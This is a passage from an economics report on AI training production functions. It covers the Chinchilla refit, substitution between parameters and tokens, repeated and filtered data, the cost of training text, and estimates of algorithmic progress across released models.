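The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, a mistake they later confirmed. Averaging made each measured improvement so small that the program searching for the best constants stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding introduced a further error for anyone who used the published numbers. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of the more exact 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

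The same fault made the original estimates look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. The refit gives a power of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Missing the best ratio of tokens to parameters raises loss only a little, because near that ratio, having more of one input mostly makes up for having less of the other. On the refitted constants, a developer with Chinchilla's budget who used 70 tokens per parameter would end up with about 3% more reducible loss than necessary, equivalent to wasting roughly 15% of the compute. Still, 15% of the half-billion dollars that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 would be $75 million.

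### How far the curve can be trusted

In their refit, Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data for their model size because the formula fitted them badly. Including them raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and nearly triples its standard error, but the best ratio only changes to about 26 tokens per parameter. The refit is therefore more reliable for deciding how to split a compute budget between model size and data than for estimating how much a larger budget would reduce loss.

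*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed various details of the original analysis and found that its advice on how to split compute between model size and training tokens held up. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had recommended a different split, partly because they did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

Extrapolating to much larger runs is riskier. Training a 16-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations is about 2,000 times larger. At that size, Besiroglu and colleagues find that their fit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

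The choice of formula also matters more when extrapolating further beyond the data. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which the size and data terms interact. On one large set of training runs, the two fit almost equally well, explaining 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation in loss. For models larger than those used in the fit, however, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large as the new formula's. With a sparser set of runs, they were six times as large at the farthest point. On the full set, though, a variant of the Chinchilla fit did better than the new formula at the farthest point. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this kind of problem the Rashomon effect, the statistical term for several quite different models describing the same data about equally well.

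### Can parameters replace tokens?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, follows from the same formula. The first step is to find how many tokens can replace one parameter without changing the loss, which is the ratio of their marginal effects:

tokens per parameter replaced = (α·A/N^(α+1)) / (β·B/D^(β+1))

When α = β, this becomes (A/B)·(D/N)^(1+α), so a 1% rise in the ratio of tokens to parameters raises the replacement rate by (1 + α)%. σ is the percentage change in the ratio when the rate changes by 1%, so it equals 1/(1 + α).

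With both exponents at 0.357, the average of the refitted values, σ is 0.74. Hao and Merrill derive the same formula and get 0.76 from the 2022 exponents. When α and β differ, σ varies with model size and training tokens, but at the compute-optimal mix it exactly equals the formula's value for the average of α and β. The three 2026 families have slightly higher values, between 0.81 and 0.83.

All these values of σ are below 1, so parameters and tokens are complements. With equal exponents, the Chinchilla formula is a CES function with an extra exponent for returns to scale, and α determines both σ and returns to scale. Unlike the compute exponent, σ does not depend on which loss defines quality.

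The next table shows what a σ of about 0.74 means for the example model. Each row gives the number of parameters needed to reach a loss of 1.974.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Compute, relative to the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 trillion | 42 billion | 1.15× |
| 1.34 trillion | 73 billion | 1× |
| 0.67 trillion | 180 billion | 1.26× |
| 0.34 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 4.3× |
| 0.17 trillion | no number is enough | – |

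Small departures from the best mix are cheap, and a developer with many customers may prefer the first row because a smaller model costs less to serve. Larger departures soon become very expensive. With 1.34 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the example's reducible loss. A developer who could expand both inputs would get the same improvement from about 56 times the compute. (The calculation assumes fresh text of constant quality, so it doesn't cover repeated or better data.)

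Hao and Merrill simplify their model by assuming that developers combine parameters and tokens in fixed proportions (σ = 0). This assumption is reasonable for the bottom rows of the table but poor for the middle rows, where a developer can halve its tokens by using 26% more compute.

### A vision system with a more useful output

Prediction loss is only distantly related to what customers pay for. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a more commercially relevant quantity, the amount of human work an image classifier could save.

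They started with a model already trained on 500 kinds of image and trained it further to sort images into 2, 10, 100 or 500 new categories. They combined these four levels of difficulty with five amounts of data, from 13 to 1,300 images per category, and four model sizes, from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. This gave 80 settings and 4,000 observations. Their formula resembles Chinchilla's but adds a third penalty, for too few training steps, because a developer can show the same images to a model many times. The formula explained 96% of the variation in observations not used to fit it.

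Li and colleagues then converted loss into labour. Drawing on psychological studies of reaction times, they assumed that the time a person needs for a classification is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. A system that removes 80% of the uncertainty therefore saves 80% of the working time. The table below gives the elasticity of labour saved with respect to each input. The small system has 25,000 images, 200,000 training steps and 250,000 parameters, and the medium one has 100,000 images, a million steps and 5 million parameters.

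| Task and system | Labour saved | Data elasticity | Training-step elasticity | Model-size elasticity | Returns to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, small | 80% | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.10 |
| 2 categories, medium | 91% | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 500 categories, small | 35% | 0.023 | 0.544 | 0.283 | 0.85 |
| 500 categories, medium | 75% | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 categories, small | 8% | 0.088 | 3.459 | 1.629 | 5.18 |
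| 1,000 categories, medium | 64% | 0.006 | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.27 |

Returns to scale are below 1 in every case but one, and they fall as the system grows. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a system that already saves 91% of the labour can save little more. The same small system has returns to scale of 0.10 on an easy task and 0.85 on a hard one, so there is no single return to training inputs, even within one type of model.

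The exception is the small system on the task with 1,000 categories. Its elasticity of 5.18 is high because the system saves only 8% of the labour to begin with, so even a small gain is large in percentage terms. Using 1% more of every input would raise the saving to about 8.4%. A hard task can indeed require a lot of spending before a system becomes useful at all, but the 5.18 estimate is weak evidence because the experiments stopped at 500 categories.

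The data elasticities are also doubtful. The fitted formula uses images per category, but it reproduces the published figures only if each category has 25,000 or 100,000 images, far more than the experiments' maximum of 1,300. If those numbers are instead totals across all categories, the data elasticity for the medium system with 500 categories rises from 0.006 to about 0.11. The exceptional case also disappears, because the formula then predicts that the small system does no better than guessing.

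Li and colleagues also estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, for each pair of inputs. Between images and model size, they report a σ of 0.98 for two categories, which is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, and 0.70 for 500 categories. They conclude that harder tasks require a developer to expand all its inputs together.

The CES case, where two inputs have the same exponent a, shows that the formula printed in their appendix is inverted. σ should be 1/(1 + a), as it is for the Chinchilla formula, but the printed formula gives 1 + a. The published values are all below 1 and match the reciprocal of the printed formula, so the inversion is probably just a mistake in the write-up. A second problem does affect the values, because the printed formula weights each input by its amount raised to a positive power, while the definition of σ requires a negative one.

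For two categories, correcting this lowers σ from 0.98 to about 0.75 between images and model size, and from 0.98 to about 0.88 between images and training steps. The values for 500 categories barely change. All the pairs are still complements, but the apparent ease of substituting data for model size on simple tasks mostly disappears.

### What these experiments leave out

Neither production function includes labour. Hoffmann and colleagues varied only parameters and tokens, and Li and colleagues treat the engineering team as a fixed cost that doesn't affect the quality of the system. A developer therefore can't use either experiment to decide whether to hire another researcher or rent more chips.

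The experiments also hold algorithms fixed, so algorithmic progress doesn't confound their estimates. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would lower reducible loss by 12% under the refitted constants, the same as doubling compute. In practice, developers improve their algorithms and increase their compute budgets at the same time, so progress between successive released models is faster than either model's scaling law would predict.

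Training experiments also cannot measure the economic value of a lower loss. Hao and Merrill assume that each customer starts paying once a model reaches some threshold of quality, and then ask how fast a profit-maximising developer could raise its training budget. If each doubling of quality adds the same amount to what customers will pay for a token, the upper limit is about 4.1-fold growth a year. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to quality, the limit is about 7.6-fold. The scaling exponents are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about customers.

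Scaling laws for reinforcement learning, where a model practises on scored tasks, are much less settled. The usual output is a success rate, which can't exceed 100%, and much of the compute goes on generating attempts, so the 6ND rule doesn't apply. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments to fit an S-shaped curve:

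success rate = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^b)

P₀ is the success rate before this training, P₁ is the ceiling, C₀ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and b sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose P₀ is 20%, P₁ is 60% and b is 1. The success rate reaches 40% at C₀, 56% at 10 times C₀, and just under 60% at 100 times C₀. The return to compute depends almost entirely on how close the model is to its ceiling.

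Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, but many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. A method that looks better in a small experiment can therefore do worse in a large one. They also used early results to predict the outcome of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, which is good evidence that the curve can be extrapolated for one method. But a run of that size costs a few hundred thousand dollars at ordinary rental prices, a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's research budget. A ceiling measured on one set of problems also may not apply to another.

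## Experiments on the quantity and quality of data

The Chinchilla formula treats every training token as new to the model and equally useful. In practice, developers can add data in several ways, with different costs and effects. They can collect more unique text, generate synthetic text, or train on the same text again, which requires only more compute. They can filter the text, which raises its average quality but leaves less of it. After pretraining (the first stage of training), they can buy worked answers from experts (demonstrations) or reinforcement-learning tasks. A single elasticity for "data" would average over all of these.

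### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), who first released *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* in 2023, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how often the text repeated. One pass through a dataset is an epoch. At a fixed compute budget, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as fresh text, but with many more, extra compute eventually achieved nothing. They described this decline with a formula:

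D̂ = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. D̂ is effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the data with repeats. It replaces D in the loss formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, tested the formula on hundreds of smaller models, which had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained for up to 16 epochs. They estimated R* at 7.75. At that value, the first repeat is worth 94% as much as fresh text, each later repeat is worth 12% less than the one before, and a dataset is never worth more than 8.75 times its size in fresh text, however often it is repeated.

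However, the formula explained only 58% of the variation in loss among their runs with repeated data. It assumes that another epoch never does harm, whereas a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and predicts new text less well, a problem called overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

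This explained 99.5% of the same variation. They estimate δ at about 1.7, so each repeat adds more to the penalty than the last. The penalty is also larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The table uses their constants for a model with 250 million parameters and a fixed stock of 200 million tokens.

| Epochs | Effective data (million tokens) | Loss, effective-data formula | Loss, penalty formula |
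|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 388 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 698 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 1,122 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 1,526 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

Under the effective-data formula, 1% more epochs has the same effect as 0.78% more fresh text at four epochs and 0.30% more at sixteen. Under the penalty formula, further epochs make the model worse after about eight, and training for sixteen would produce a worse model than stopping at four.

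The two studies also give opposite advice on how to use compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the older study's use of Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in the older study's single-epoch runs, which repeat no data. When the constants are instead fitted to the older study's own runs, its method also leads to larger models.

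Lovelace and colleagues then used each formula to choose a model size and number of epochs, and trained the resulting models. With 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, the effective-data formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and the resulting model's loss was 0.09 lower. That model was about twice as large as any they had used to fit their formula, so the comparison tested whether the formula could extrapolate, although still far below frontier scale.

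### Using compute to save text

The training method also affects how much a developer can get from a fixed stock of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They therefore asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute.

With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step, which discourages memorisation, and the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger weight decay, the loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so the loss of a single model stays above 3.43 however large the model is.

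Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each was enough to beat that limit. Kim and colleagues project that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of techniques. They also trained one small model to imitate eight, which kept 83% of the gain from averaging without the need to run eight models for every answer.

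The σ of about 0.74 between parameters and tokens therefore describes one training method. A developer who can change the method can replace more text with compute. Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks to AI progress, but they also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, as these techniques do.

The figure of 5.17 is rough because it is extrapolated from small models to infinite compute. It was also measured on 200 million tokens, so it could understate what a developer would gain by repeating 10 trillion. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows, in theory for a simple linear model and in experiments with language models, that the number of useful epochs grows with the size of the dataset.

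### Filtering depends on the compute budget

A developer who filters out nine tenths of a dataset has to use the remainder ten times to train for as long. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that, with an adjusted training recipe, up to ten epochs of a heavily filtered dataset could beat one epoch of the ten-times-larger dataset that contained it. Ten epochs of the small dataset take the same compute as one epoch of the large one, so the gain came from the quality of the data.

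Larger compute budgets favour looser data filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web dataset, ranked by how well each document matched a set of target tests. Keeping 3% was best at 10^20 training operations, 10% at around 10^22, and 30% beyond 10^23. In the paper's fit, the best share to keep grows as compute to the power 0.25. If this trend continues from 30% at 10^23 operations, the best share reaches 100% at about 10^25, less than a large modern training run uses.

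That extension extrapolates a hundredfold beyond the data, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experiments with scarce text and abundant compute, in which unfiltered text gave the best results. Its explanation is that convincing falsehoods, which would do real harm, are rare in web text. This need not conflict with the results of Fang and colleagues, who trained for at most ten epochs. A developer with a much larger budget would have to repeat the filtered text many more times, and the resulting overfitting would outweigh the benefit of higher-quality text.

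### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" for any improvement that more compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of it comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though he considers their designs and training set-ups practically identical. He attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions resembling benchmark tests. Millidge admits that his evidence is "theoretically just vibes" and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute.

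The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website later published an experiment of this kind, *pretraining progress is mostly data*. It combines seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), with seven public text collections from the same period, at compute budgets of up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the experiment scores every model on the same ten tests, mostly multiple choice.

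The gain from new data can then be expressed as a compute multiplier. If a model needs 10^19 operations to reach a given score when trained on the old text and 8.3 × 10^17 when trained on the new text, the multiplier is 12. The experiment's estimates are 12 for the change in data between 2019 and 2025 and 3.7 for the change in model recipes.

Changing both the recipe and the data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, so the gains overlap. If both separate figures use the 2019 baseline, new data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 with the old recipe but only about 4 with the new one. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the total gain is then 92% if the data changes first and 52% if the recipe does. Both shares support Millidge, though 52% does so only narrowly.

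The result may not hold at frontier scale, because a run of 10^26 operations is ten million times larger than the largest in the experiment. Strict filtering helps smaller models more, which would inflate data's share, while some algorithms help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16.

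The estimate of data's share could be too low because of other omissions, namely synthetic text, expert demonstrations and reinforcement-learning tasks, which are central to Millidge's argument. The result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a mixture that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, but a coding test might well reverse that order.

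Synthetic data make it even harder to separate the contribution of data from that of compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the training compute. This 33-fold reduction excludes the compute used to train BERT. If one company trains on another's outputs, some of the gain that appears to come from better data comes from compute that the other company paid for.

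### Demonstrations and practice tasks

There is much less evidence on data used after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares repeating a small set of demonstrations that contain long written-out reasoning with using more demonstrations once each, for the same total amount of training. Repetition sometimes worked better even when new examples were available. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on just 200 examples also lost less of its general knowledge.

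Where repeating a smaller set of examples worked better than training on a larger set, the return to extra examples at fixed compute was negative. The return could still be positive for a developer who also added compute, so anyone reporting an elasticity for demonstrations would have to state how compute changes.

The number of examples is also a poor measure of the quantity of data. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which the complexity of the examples, such as the depth of their reasoning, often mattered most. Quality came next, and greater variety had diminishing returns.

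No published elasticity appears to exist for reinforcement-learning environments. To estimate one, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks, with equal compute, and test them on unfamiliar work. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning can't be used for this because its only input is compute.

Even if such an experiment were run, its result might not hold for long. A task teaches a model little if the model always succeeds or always fails, so the same tasks can be too hard for one model and too easy for its successor. Accounts and released models don't provide the missing evidence either. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research spending that goes to data among the biggest unknowns, and Epoch AI finds too little public information on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

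### The price of text

Developers have collected most of their pretraining text from the web without paying its authors, so their spending on data greatly understates how much they use. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write as much text as each of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 was trained on.

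Kandpal and Raffel assumed that people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A trillion words would then cost about $2.1 billion. At three quarters of a word per token, the text for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would cost $16 billion to write, nearly 2,000 times the $8.3 million it would cost to rent the chips for the 100-billion-parameter example in the section on company accounts. They estimated the ratio at about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

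They deliberately chose low figures. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, although its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce before printing. It values a novel at $150, a twentieth of the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

But the cost of replacing text isn't what a developer would pay for it in a market. The text already exists, people mostly wrote it for other reasons, and any number of developers can train on the same copy. A developer who had to pay by the word would also buy less text, choose it more carefully and repeat it more often.

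Both prices give badly wrong estimates when used to infer an elasticity from cost shares. If text is free, its share of the cost of the example training run is zero, and at replacement cost its share is more than 99.9%. Both are far from the experimental result, in which the refitted Chinchilla constants give tokens and parameters the same elasticity at the best mix. Applying the spending rule requires the price of the next batch of useful text, such as another publisher's archive, which developers seldom disclose.

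## Comparisons across released models: separating compute from better algorithms

Training experiments hold algorithms fixed, so they can't measure how fast algorithms improve. Researchers can estimate this from released models, which come from different years and used very different amounts of compute. They estimate how much of the improvement from older to newer models the extra compute would explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Robert Solow used a similar method for the US economy in 1957, subtracting the growth that extra capital and labour could explain and treating the remainder as productivity growth.

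That remainder includes anything the economist fails to measure. For AI models, this includes better data, which developers pay for. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge estimates that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, and believes most of it comes from large AI developers.

### Progress as a residual

The simplest version of the method is a regression across models:

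C = k + b·ln T + c·t + error

In the equation C = k + b ln T + ct, C is a model's capability score, T is its training compute, t is its release date in years, and k is a constant. The slope b is the number of points gained when ln T rises by 1, or when compute is multiplied by about 2.7. The coefficient c is the number of points gained each year at constant compute. If algorithmic efficiency, A, works only by multiplying compute, then ln A grows by c/b a year. Doubling every capability score would double both b and c, so this estimate of progress would not change.

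Suppose one model scores 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and another, released two years later and trained with five times the compute, scores 150. Cunningham and colleagues estimate b at about 6.5 ECI points, which means each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. The fivefold increase therefore accounts for 6.5 × ln 5, or about 10.5 points, of the 25-point gain. Gaining the other 14.5 points through compute alone would take about nine times as much compute again. By this estimate, algorithmic efficiency rose about ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

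The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the slope, b. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression of the ECI on compute that omits release date overstates b. The comparison within Meta's Llama families, described in the section on production functions, gives a slope of about 4, or 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. With that slope, the same two models imply a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year at a slope of 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless treat the response of capability to compute as the best-measured term in their model.

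### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

Most later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and measured each one's loss on standard collections of text. Their equation adds progress over time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−p·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−q·t)

Here A and B are the constants from the Chinchilla formula, and p and q set how fast the penalties for limited parameters and limited data shrink each year. They left out the irreducible loss, E, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Effective parameters grow at a rate of p/α and effective data at q/β. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the gain in effective compute is the sum of the two rates.

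Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7-fold progress a year (1.8 to 6.3). They extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2014 and 2023, though no comparison within their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period.

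Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by the time horizon, using tests from the research organisation METR. From two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, they find that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. At an elasticity of 0.45, growth at that rate requires effective compute to grow roughly 14-fold a year. If physical compute grew about fourfold, algorithms account for the remaining 3.5-fold or so. Their published estimate of the annual algorithmic contribution is 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

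This calculation is also sensitive to the elasticity. The conversion formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, gave an elasticity of 0.62, which would cut the estimate to about 1.7-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues also warn that two model families are a narrow basis for a general result.

Epoch AI's 2026 review gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress across all of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement based on several studies. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far.

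| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| The same study with updated data, as reported by Epoch AI | Loss | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2–50× across model families |
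| The same paper, ordinary regression | Combined benchmark scores | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | none given here |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from several studies | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end in 2023. Since then, developers have greatly improved post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times the training compute on some science and maths tests. If developers made that one-off gain over two years, it would multiply the annual rate of progress by 3.2, raising it from threefold to nearly tenfold.

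An economist who leaves out post-training compute, for lack of public figures, will understate the growth in compute and attribute some of its effect to better algorithms. Training models specifically to do well on benchmarks can also make the contribution of better algorithms look larger than it is.

Estimates also depend on which models are compared. The regressions measure average progress, while MIRI tracks the models that set records for efficiency. A record-setter may be a distilled model, whose training compute excludes the compute used to train the larger model it imitates. Trends drawn through a few such models can also be absurd. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month, algorithmic efficiency would rise 244-millionfold in a year.

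Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI calculates that this implies algorithmic progress of two- to fivefold a year. Because the two models used similar compute, there is no need to subtract the effect of compute growth, but converting the better score into a compute saving still requires an estimate of how much scores rise with compute.

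*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three estimates of the rate nearly agree: the 8-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate based on the falling prices of open models. Their agreement only weakly supports any one figure, because the first describes pretraining and the third describes what customers pay.

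### Do some developers get more from the same compute?

Ho and colleagues' regression gives all developers the same algorithms on any given date. If the better developers also have more compute, part of their skill will look like an effect of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, therefore estimate a separate effect for each major developer. They use 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

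ln(y/(1 − y)) = k + 0.79·log₁₀ T + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The score, y, is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute.

The period effects measure the progress that all developers shared. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, this progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the annual increase was roughly 3.5-fold, close to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate.

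Mertens and colleagues then use a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors in their regression. They add the factors in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit.

| Source of variation in scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% across all models, 45% among ten major developers |
| Shared progress over time | 3–10%, depending on the sample |
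| Developer | 14–34%, depending on the sample |
| Differences between individual models | 32–47%, depending on the sample |

All ten major developers get more from a unit of compute than small developers do. The advantage is 2.3-fold for DeepSeek and 60-fold for Microsoft, but Microsoft's figure probably reflects its choice of models more than its general skill. Its Phi models are small and were trained on large amounts of synthetic text, and the regression excludes the compute used to produce that text. Mertens and colleagues include "teacher models" and high-quality datasets in what they call secret sauce.

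Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a set of hard maths problems, it would need 186 times as much. Some of the gap comes from models that specialise in particular subjects. Some may also come from developers improving their methods over time, because the regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period.

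Compute matters much more at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute. By the estimated slope, the extra compute adds 2.9 to the log-odds, while the 7.5-fold shared progress adds 0.7. Mertens and colleagues find that compute alone can explain the whole improvement. Better methods matter more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold.

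The frontier result compares only two models, one of which, GPT-4.5, was unusually compute-heavy. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the later work on reasoning. More importantly, the regression assumes that each improvement has the same compute multiplier for small and large models, which experiments contradict.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They began with ablation experiments, in which they removed or replaced one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method for encoding each word's position in the text. Each component saved less than half the compute, and most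 saved much less.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied, they would have made a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

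They found much of the missing progress in the comparison of LSTMs and transformers described in the section on data. The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as compute rises. By contrast, the changes made to transformers after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

To see how such a gain grows, suppose reducible loss falls with compute T as T^(−0.06) under an old design and as T^(−0.09) under a new one. At equal loss, the factor by which the new design cuts compute grows as T^(1 − 0.06/0.09), the cube root of the old design's compute. If the new design needs a tenth of the compute to match an old-design run of 10^16 operations, it needs a thousandth to match one of 10^22.

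Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to a typical large run in 2023, about 10^22 operations. They estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from adopting Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens. The 3.7-fold estimate assumes that developers had been following Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice. Other improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla changes, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

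The 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 is 2.1-fold a year, or about 2.4-fold with the same allowances for data and token-splitting as in the small-scale total. The small-scale total of 76-fold is only 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Without the allowances, the gain at 10^16 operations could be as low as 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware.

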